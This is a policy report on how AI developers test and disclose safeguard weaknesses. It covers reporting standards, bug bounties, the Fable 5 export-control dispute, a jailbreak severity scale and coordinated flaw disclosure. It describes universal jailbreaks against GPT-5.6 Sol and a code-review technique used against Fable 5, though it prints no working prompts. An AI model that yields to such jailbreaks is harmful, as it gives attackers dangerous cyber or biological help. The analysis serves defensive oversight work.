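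McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not the quality of the test. A company could score well by admitting that it ran a badly designed test once and didn't try to get past the safeguards. They warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The score also counts only what appears in the model report, so a company gets no credit for details in another paper.

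STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming either. Many of its criteria would be useful there, but McCaslin and colleagues don't consider them sufficient. Unlike a benchmark, which has a fixed number of questions, a red team decides what to try next as it learns. Companies may also see less need for numbers in red-teaming. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of it as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for automated, quantitative tests.

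### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three settled disagreements together. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

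Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one company for some test, eight of them fully. No company met any of the other seven, even partly. Companies met fewer criteria for individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

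None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what evidence would have overturned its overall conclusion. Anthropic came closest to doing the last of these. It published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how results from different benchmarks would combine to change the conclusion. OpenAI has indicative thresholds of this kind internally. The researchers suggest that companies publish theirs as a guide, without promising to follow them rigidly.

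Missing details can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have known about this recommendation when it published its report, but readers who saw only the equal scores would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

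Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Still, readers will care much more about a model's safeguards if they know it matches experts than if they know only that it beats earlier models.

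The three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show whether they ignored it. The study also excluded red-teaming. The study is good evidence of what the best capability reports lacked in early 2025, but weak evidence about the system cards of 2026. The researchers had the impression that reports were getting more detailed.

Kaur's preliminary review of nine company documents found only one harm rate reported with both exact counts. It also found that none of the companies reported how closely the results for related prompts or repeated answers agreed, so readers can't calculate a reliable margin of error even for that rate.

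### Promises to prove that safeguards work

Unlike system cards, which describe what a company did, safety frameworks describe what it plans to do about severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies for the organisation SaferAI. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

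The scores were particularly low on proof that misuse safeguards are good enough.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| A description of how good the safeguards must be | 75% | OpenAI |
| A measurable target for them | 10% at most | – |
| Proof that the safeguards meet the requirement | 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
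| Checks of this by an outside party | 25% | G42, OpenAI |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | – |

A score of 25% means a company has partly addressed a point but given few details. Anthropic and Meta, for instance, promised to stress-test their safeguards, and OpenAI listed possible ways to check whether its own work. None of the three showed that safeguards that pass these tests would keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI and G42 made outside checks optional.

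Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of a measurable target. This is easy to check, but a company could meet it by testing only weak attacks. A better target would specify who attacks and for how long, for example that ten separate expert teams with 100 hours each find no universal jailbreak. A company could still choose poor experts, so this target would also need an outside check.

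These scores measure written commitments, and companies' practice can be better or worse. Anthropic's long report on its ASL-3 safeguards doesn't count toward its score because the report isn't part of its framework. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

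Companies' rankings change when graders use different evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six areas, including companies' research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues note that the index places Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas their own grading gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Readers can therefore learn little about a company's safeguards from its overall grade unless they check what the grader counted.

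### Tests that nobody reports

All of these reviews start from documents that companies chose to publish. A developer could run several tests, publish the one with the best result and still satisfy most of the criteria.

A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety when a report omits other tests. In an earlier example, a red team broke 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed attack campaign cut the odds that a system was risky by a factor of nine. Suppose instead that the developer commissions five separate campaigns and publishes only one that failed to break the system. If the system is risky, the chance that at least one of the five fails is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If it is acceptable, at least one failure is almost certain. The published result then cuts the odds by a factor of only about 2.4. With twenty campaigns, the factor falls to about 1.1, so the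 result provides almost no evidence. Readers who know about only one campaign can't correct for this.

McCaslin and colleagues cite cases in which companies tested many variants of a model on general benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They worry that the same could happen in safety testing, but don't report a case. STREAM offers some protection by requiring developers to either publish the results of important variations, such as tests with different safeguards, or state that they ran none. A developer that does neither loses credit, so it would have to make a false statement to hide a result without losing credit.

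Preregistration would protect readers better. Before testing, the developer would file a dated plan listing the tests and how it will interpret the results, so readers could later compare the plan with the report. Kaur recommends preregistering the harm categories, the harm rates a test should be able to detect, and the criteria for release.

Preregistering test plans seems to be very rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that collects about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models and marks what is missing. Each benchmark record has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and the researchers found it empty in every record. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied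 about 17% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, and only some of those are safety tests. Some blanks may also be details that a company published but the tool did not collect. More seriously, Reuel and colleagues can flag missing details only for known results, so they cannot detect a result that nobody has mentioned.

Outside testing also helps, since a company can't easily hide a bad result that someone else has published. But 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection had results from only one party. Of 181 groups of results from several organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Different test settings probably explain part of this, which is another reason to publish the settings.

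### What a safeguard test report needs

STREAM's criteria need some additions for red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly affect what a red team finds.

The table lists eight things a report must contain for outsiders to interpret it, and what they can't conclude if each one is missing. The last column applies the list to how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card (July 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

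| Item | What readers can't conclude without it | GPT-5.6 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm and definition of success | Whether a clean result rules out narrow jailbreaks | Cyberattacks; universal jailbreaks, some of which lasted through long tasks |
| Version tested and safeguards active | Whether the result applies to the released product | Successive versions up to launch; no results for the final repairs |
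| Testers' skill, access and information | Whether ordinary attackers could do the same | Government specialists who saw the policies, the monitor's reasoning and the filters' verdicts |
| Time spent and reason for stopping | How long the safeguards hold up | Often hours per jailbreak; no total hours or number of testers |
| Number of separate attempts and successes | How often an attack works | A universal jailbreak in every round; no number of rounds or jailbreaks |
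| Ability without safeguards and after a jailbreak | Whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything useful | About equal on public hacking tests |
| How often the same method breaks a system known to be weak | Whether a failed search means anything | Not needed, because the testers succeeded |
| Repairs, and new attacks on the repaired system | Whether the weakness is gone | Work to block the reported jailbreaks; the institute expected to find similar ones |

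OpenAI described the testers' access well. It also compared the model's ability with and without a jailbreak, while many developers in the earlier reviews reported nothing comparable.

OpenAI did worse at reporting numbers. The counts it left out would not help anyone attack the model, so STREAM's exception for dangerous details wouldn't justify omitting them. Without them, readers can't tell whether the repeated repairs made the system harder to break. If the time to the first universal jailbreak rose from one hour in the first round to twenty in the last, the repairs helped a lot, but if it stayed at two hours, they mostly blocked the attacks testers had already found.

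A ninth item is the rule for deciding on a release, which must be set before the tests begin. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol although the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every round, so OpenAI evidently didn't require that there be none. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI was also relying on other protections. But readers can't properly judge the decision without knowing which result would have stopped the release. The developer should file the rule with its list of planned tests, because a system card written afterwards can't prove that either existed in advance.

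## How outsiders report jailbreaks and who grades them

Many of the people who look for jailbreaks after a model's release work for neither the developer nor a government institute. When one of them finds a working method, the public benefits only if the finder can tell the developer, the developer fixes the weakness, and other companies with the same weakness hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this process fails at nearly every step. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

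### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

Whether a channel for reporting jailbreaks exists depends on the company and the kind of harm. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers biological threats. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful questions, free access to a model with the current filters, and up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April, offering $25,000 to the first person to get all five of its biology questions answered with a single jailbreak prompt. OpenAI later doubled the reward and announced that after 27 July it would accept only attacks on GPT-5.6.

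Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. When it restored Fable 5, it also launched an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have and accept only traditional security flaws, such as access to other people's accounts. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and describe Google's rules a little differently. They say Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its vulnerability programme, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

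| Channel for jailbreaks | Who can use it | What the finder may publish | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | That the programme exists and that they take part | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks on Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, after agreeing the timing | None |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants and invited testers, under an NDA | No prompts, answers or findings | $50,000 |
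| Google | Users, through feedback buttons and a legal form | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by e-mail | – | – |
| Meta | No channel reported | – | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's options for reporting jailbreaks. Users can mark an answer as unsafe but get no acknowledgement, and Google warns on its legal form that it may take no action. Both options only let users report a particular answer, not describe a method, so they are nearly useless for reporting a universal jailbreak.

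Barton-Cooper also describes sending a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025. He writes that his screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a highly destructive chemical weapon, and that he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

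Anthropic's general security policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an e-mail address for reporting them. The two writers therefore go too far when they claim that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely. Still, an address is a weak channel if nobody promises to reply, and finders may not know about it. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted were unaware of existing ways to report flaws to Anthropic and OpenAI.

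Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. There is evidence for both views. In an Anthropic experiment, rapid retraining blocked most later attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's repairs. Google is probably right that individual reports won't solve the general problem, but that doesn't explain why it wouldn't want to receive them.

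### What the finder signs

Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak without its consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that this secrecy has no end date, though they accept that it addresses a real danger. An attacker can copy a published jailbreak before the company has fixed it, which is much faster than inventing one.

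They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies.

When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it sets deadlines for disclosing them. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it aims to publish details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. It has some reason to treat jailbreaks differently, since a small variation may get past the repaired filter. But this only justifies keeping the method secret, because attackers would learn very little from knowing only that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in April.

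The NDA also makes it harder to warn Anthropic's competitors. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each company. A participant in the biology bounty who did this with a jailbreak would seem to break the NDA unless Anthropic had agreed to the disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous.

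Some skilled people may stay away because of these terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Commenters on the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's bounty. But a few comments can't show how many skilled testers refuse to take part, and the companies have not published how many accepted applicants decline to sign.

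### Who decides what a finding is worth

In both biology programmes, the company that built the safeguards also grades the attacks on them. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and makes the decision at its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI requires the winning prompt to work from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and decides for itself whether to reward partial success. A prompt that got all five answers but triggered moderation would not qualify for the full reward. That is reasonable if triggering moderation leads to a ban, but a finder can't judge this without knowing how quickly OpenAI responds.

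Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks, since they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. The incentive is real, and the choice of grading criterion can completely change a result. In Anthropic's first bounty, even the best reports did much worse under stricter scoring. This doesn't show that any company has dishonestly downgraded a finding, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave document no such case.

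The writers draw on Gleave's own experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has contacts at others. Even with that access, he finds that companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to make repairs, and don't guarantee that they will act. A company may be right to dispute a finding, but his account doesn't show how often that was the case. To make these disputes easier to settle, the writers want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them. A finder could appeal to an independent expert, and if the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

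### How one report took Fable 5 offline

In the Fable 5 dispute, a company and a government graded the same finding differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Officials also heard from at least five other companies that evening and the next morning. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

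The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

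The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull it. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details of the threat. These accounts come from interested parties, most of them unnamed. Anthropic wrote in its statement that evening that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, so it knew something of the substance by then. It didn't say when it had found out.

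Anthropic and government officials also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She has relevant experience, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report.

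The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. The company named eight other models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration, a claim that anyone with Amazon's report could check. The government published no comparable analysis, and Gold notes that the Commerce Department did not say which changes to Fable 5 had led it to lift the controls.

Two further claims remain allegations. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan adds that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their conversations. The entertainment site We Got This Covered, relaying Politico, reports that a senior official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Even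 if it had, confirming that a technique works doesn't show how much it would help an attacker.

Amazon's report led to two models being taken offline in about a day, while Barton-Cooper's e-mail to SpaceXAI got an automated reply. If his description and Anthropic's are both accurate, Barton-Cooper's finding seems to have been more serious but got much less attention. The cases involved different companies and models, so the comparison is imperfect, but being able to call the White House evidently helps a finder get a response.

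### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic concluded that developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have none to decide when to step in. It is developing a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft after Fable 5 returned. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

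| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker who knows it still needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
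| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single answer reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

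Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have counted as serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every security scanner now detects it.

Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Officials who thought it unlocked dangerous abilities would have given it a higher score for capability gain. Both sides would have seen from the scores exactly where they disagreed, and they could have settled much of the argument by running the same prompts on other models. But the draft doesn't provide for an independent grader. Graders can't lower the total, so a company that wanted to be lenient would have to do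 it in the four individual scores.

The scale also has some awkward consequences. Capability gain depends on what other AI models will do, so a jailbreak can score low because competitors have weak safeguards. Discoverability depends partly on whether the finder keeps the method secret. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it also lets a company lower the score by getting the finder to sign an NDA, even though someone else may already have found the same method.

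Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its September system cards report no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, a term that matches the top level of the severity scale. If Anthropic meant that level, testers could have found jailbreaks at the "high" level without contradicting the cards.

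### What computer security does differently

Software companies and the researchers who find their bugs have argued about secrecy for decades, and their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the company or to a neutral coordinator. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. It contacts every affected company, and everyone keeps the flaw secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the companies prepare repairs. When that time ends, the coordinator publishes an advisory so that users know what to update and the companies can't bury the finding.

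Jailbreaks don't fit this procedure neatly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning models need a specialised version of it. One difficulty is deciding when a repair is finished. A software patch can often remove a flaw completely, but a retrained filter only makes a jailbreak less likely to work. Even the filter that Anthropic retrained against Amazon's technique doesn't block it every time, and nobody knows how well it blocks untested variations. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies people have downloaded, so publishing an advisory would alert attackers to a weakness that many users could never fix.

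A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Suppose three companies learn of one on the same day and need a week, a month and six months, respectively, to block it. If the coordinator publishes the method after a week, attackers can use it on the other two companies' models. If it waits for the slowest company, the public doesn't find out for six months. The coordinator could avoid most of this problem by announcing early that a universal jailbreak exists, how severe it is and which companies have blocked it, while withholding the method. Naming the companies that haven't finished would put pressure on them, but it would also tell attackers which models are still vulnerable.

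### One report for several companies

At present, the person who finds a flaw usually has to coordinate its disclosure among developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when a flaw probably affects both. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, three let finders stay anonymous and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two included a question about whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to. Developers need to know this to decide how quickly to act.

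The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which may use it to share jailbreaks privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until they do, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member can't assume the others will hear about it.

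Researchers have proposed a more open arrangement since at least March 2025, when *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced a 34-author paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper recommended coordination centres for flaws that carry over from one developer's models to another's. In July 2026, a group including several of the same people released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that is a first attempt to build part of this arrangement. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

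The finder of a flaw starts the report form by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and ends there, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and the finder can fill in up to 30. The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can keep the file or send it to developers, government agencies and flaw databases of their choice.

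CERT/CC plans to bring these reports into its disclosure process. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* that it could then give flaws standard identification numbers and notify all affected companies and users. But MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) says the reporting tool is at the demo stage and sends reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

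FLARE-AI saves the finder time, but it doesn't rate a jailbreak's severity or oblige anyone to fix it. It also makes it easy to send a dangerous method to many recipients at once, which increases the risk of a leak. For a biological jailbreak, it would probably be safer to send everyone a short warning and give the full prompts only to the developers who need them.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would check who is reporting a jailbreak, grade it by one public standard with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would credit and pay the finder, and publish how often each model is jailbroken, how severely, and how long repairs take. These figures would let outsiders compare companies' repairs, which almost nothing published today allows.

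The plan depends on companies that have little obligation to join. They would also fund the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need rules to stop its largest funders from influencing the grades. Some public money or a legal duty to take part would make it more independent. A US executive order of 2 June provides for a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to participate. That body might accept cyber jailbreaks, but a jailbreak that yields help with a biological weapon seems to fall outside its scope.

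## Whether disclosure gives outsiders grounds for trust

Publishing what a company's red teams tried and found should give outsiders better reasons to trust or distrust its safeguards. Most proposals for reporting standards, audits and clearinghouses assume this. They aim for external assurance, which is justified confidence among outsiders that a safety claim is true. For that, a published report has to be true, complete and detailed enough to interpret, someone competent and independent has to check it, and a bad result has to have consequences.

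### What fails if a step is missing

In the earlier example, a red team breaks 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, that cuts the odds that the system is risky by a factor of nine, but only if the company reports honestly. Suppose instead that companies whose systems break still report a clean result half the time. Clean reports would then cover 55% of risky systems and 95% of acceptable ones, and a clean report would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.7. If an outside checker caught four out of five false reports, the factor would rise to 4.8. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that a check can matter as much as the testers' skill.

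McCaslin and colleagues list corporate scandals that show how such reports go wrong. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, so more detail about the tests would not have made the figures true. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, so doctors had incomplete information. The tobacco industry relied on flawed research and selectively funded friendly scientists, which readers without the expertise to judge the studies could easily have missed. A report can also be true and complete but too vague about hours, counts and access for anyone to check.

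Publishing test results does least to ensure the last step, that the results have consequences. OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had broken GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, and released the model anyway. The system card gave readers good reason to conclude that specialists could get past the safeguards. Disclosure can therefore give outsiders a more accurate view of a model's safeguards while reducing their confidence in them.

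If a company has to cancel a release whenever its red team succeeds, it has a reason to hire a weaker red team. Regulators could reduce this incentive by penalising companies that fail to test or that hide a result, and by giving those that report a weakness time to repair it.

### What outsiders can do with a published test

If a company's report is detailed enough, outsiders can find things the company missed. Reed and colleagues, for instance, could add the comparison with human experts that Google had left out of its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin and colleagues note that in-house teams and contractors often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgments more likely.

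Disclosing the details of a test can also expose its weaknesses. The result of Anthropic's public cyber competition would have looked much more impressive if the company had not disclosed the conditions.

Publishing results doesn't by itself make them comparable across companies, but if the companies also report their test conditions, readers can at least see which numbers they shouldn't compare.

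McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation also helps government officials avoid too much or too little caution. Closer reading would hurt a company that has overstated its safeguards, but a company whose safeguards are better than officials fear could use the documentation to show them why.

### Help for attackers

Dangerous people also read what companies publish. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A system card that included a working jailbreak would directly help such a group.

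Readers can judge a test without learning the method. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends that developers publish as much about their safeguards as they can without making them ineffective. Where details are sensitive, a developer might share them only with national security authorities. For each red-team exercise, the developer should record the risk it addresses, the goal, the team's expertise, resources, access and time, a summary of the results, and the team's own interpretation of them. None of this would help an attacker much. System cards rarely include the team's interpretation, which would be useful because testers may think that the company has concluded too much from their work.

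Attackers can still use published results to decide what to try first. If testers needed five hours to bypass a model's biology safeguards and ten minutes to bypass the rest, an attacker who reads this knows which are weaker. But the attacker could have learned that by trying for ten minutes, so secrecy would mostly keep the information from customers. The danger is greater when specialists have found a gap in a strong safeguard and the developer hasn't repaired it yet.

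In such cases it makes sense to delay publication, as long as the delay has a limit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets one for findings by independent evaluators whom companies give access after release. A company that has signed the safety chapter may not delay or block publication of these findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The company could stretch that exception, since a jailbreak is often hard to fix completely, but using it to hold back a short notice that a jailbreak exists would be harder to justify.

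### Selective reporting and flattering tests

A company can publish a true report about an easy test. If customers or regulators reward high refusal rates, developers will probably report how often their models refuse plainly worded requests, and that number can improve faster than the safeguards do.

If a company's test is too easy, publishing more detail about it might reveal the problem but would not solve it. Outside testers who choose their own attacks can do more to solve it, and preregistration makes it harder for the company to hide unwelcome results.

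Transcripts help readers check the grading. Under the Commission's code, a company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If graders had misjudged 10% of the answers, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one misjudged answer, and thirty samples would have a 96% chance. The AI Office can request more samples, and it probably should when a release depends on the test.

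### Written findings and liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because plaintiffs might use the record to establish negligence. They suggest that this fear may also lead companies to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They give no example of a company ignoring a report for this reason, but they do show that liability matters to the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then retreated after a public backlash.

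The concern is reasonable but weaker when the law requires records. Companies then can't protect themselves by staying ignorant, and careful companies face no more legal exposure than careless ones. A court might also fault a developer for never looking for an obvious weakness.

Legislators could limit how far a company's records count as evidence against it. Companies that sign the Commission's code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a similar rule for red-team findings would give staff less reason to avoid writing them down. But a voluntary code probably wouldn't stop a court from considering the report, so the protection would have to come from legislation. That protection should cover the act of reporting, not the harm a weakness causes. Otherwise a company could report a serious weakness, leave it unfixed and escape responsibility.

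Outside testers face legal risks because probing a model for harmful answers usually violates the developer's usage policies. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Without such a promise, the people best placed to check a company's claims are those it has invited.

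### Red teaming as a performance

Some critics doubt that red-teaming deserves much trust. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call it "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, ranks them by risk, fixes them and verifies that the fixes don't cause new ones. They also object that AI companies usually test systems they have already built. They want companies to use red-teaming as soon as somebody proposes a system, because it began in the military as a way to question plans and assumptions.

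The UK institute's work with OpenAI meets much of the first standard, since OpenAI made fixes and the testers then attacked again. But readers can tell whether a company learned from the testing only if it also publishes the fixes and retests.

The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because by the time a model is nearly ready, the company has spent heavily on it and has strong reasons to prefer problems it can fix quickly. Earlier questions, such as whether to offer a certain ability to the public at all, rarely appear in a system card, and a safeguard test can't settle them, however well the company reports it.

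Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare AI developers' safety claims with official claims about terrorism or migration. In their view, the public accepts such claims because it sees organisations carry out risk-management routines, even though the tools behind those routines can't guarantee safety.

Their technical argument draws on software testing. The number of paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has about 10^18 paths, and checking a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore check a sample and infer the rest, which requires assumptions about how errors are distributed. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than that program has paths, so the problem is worse for its testers.

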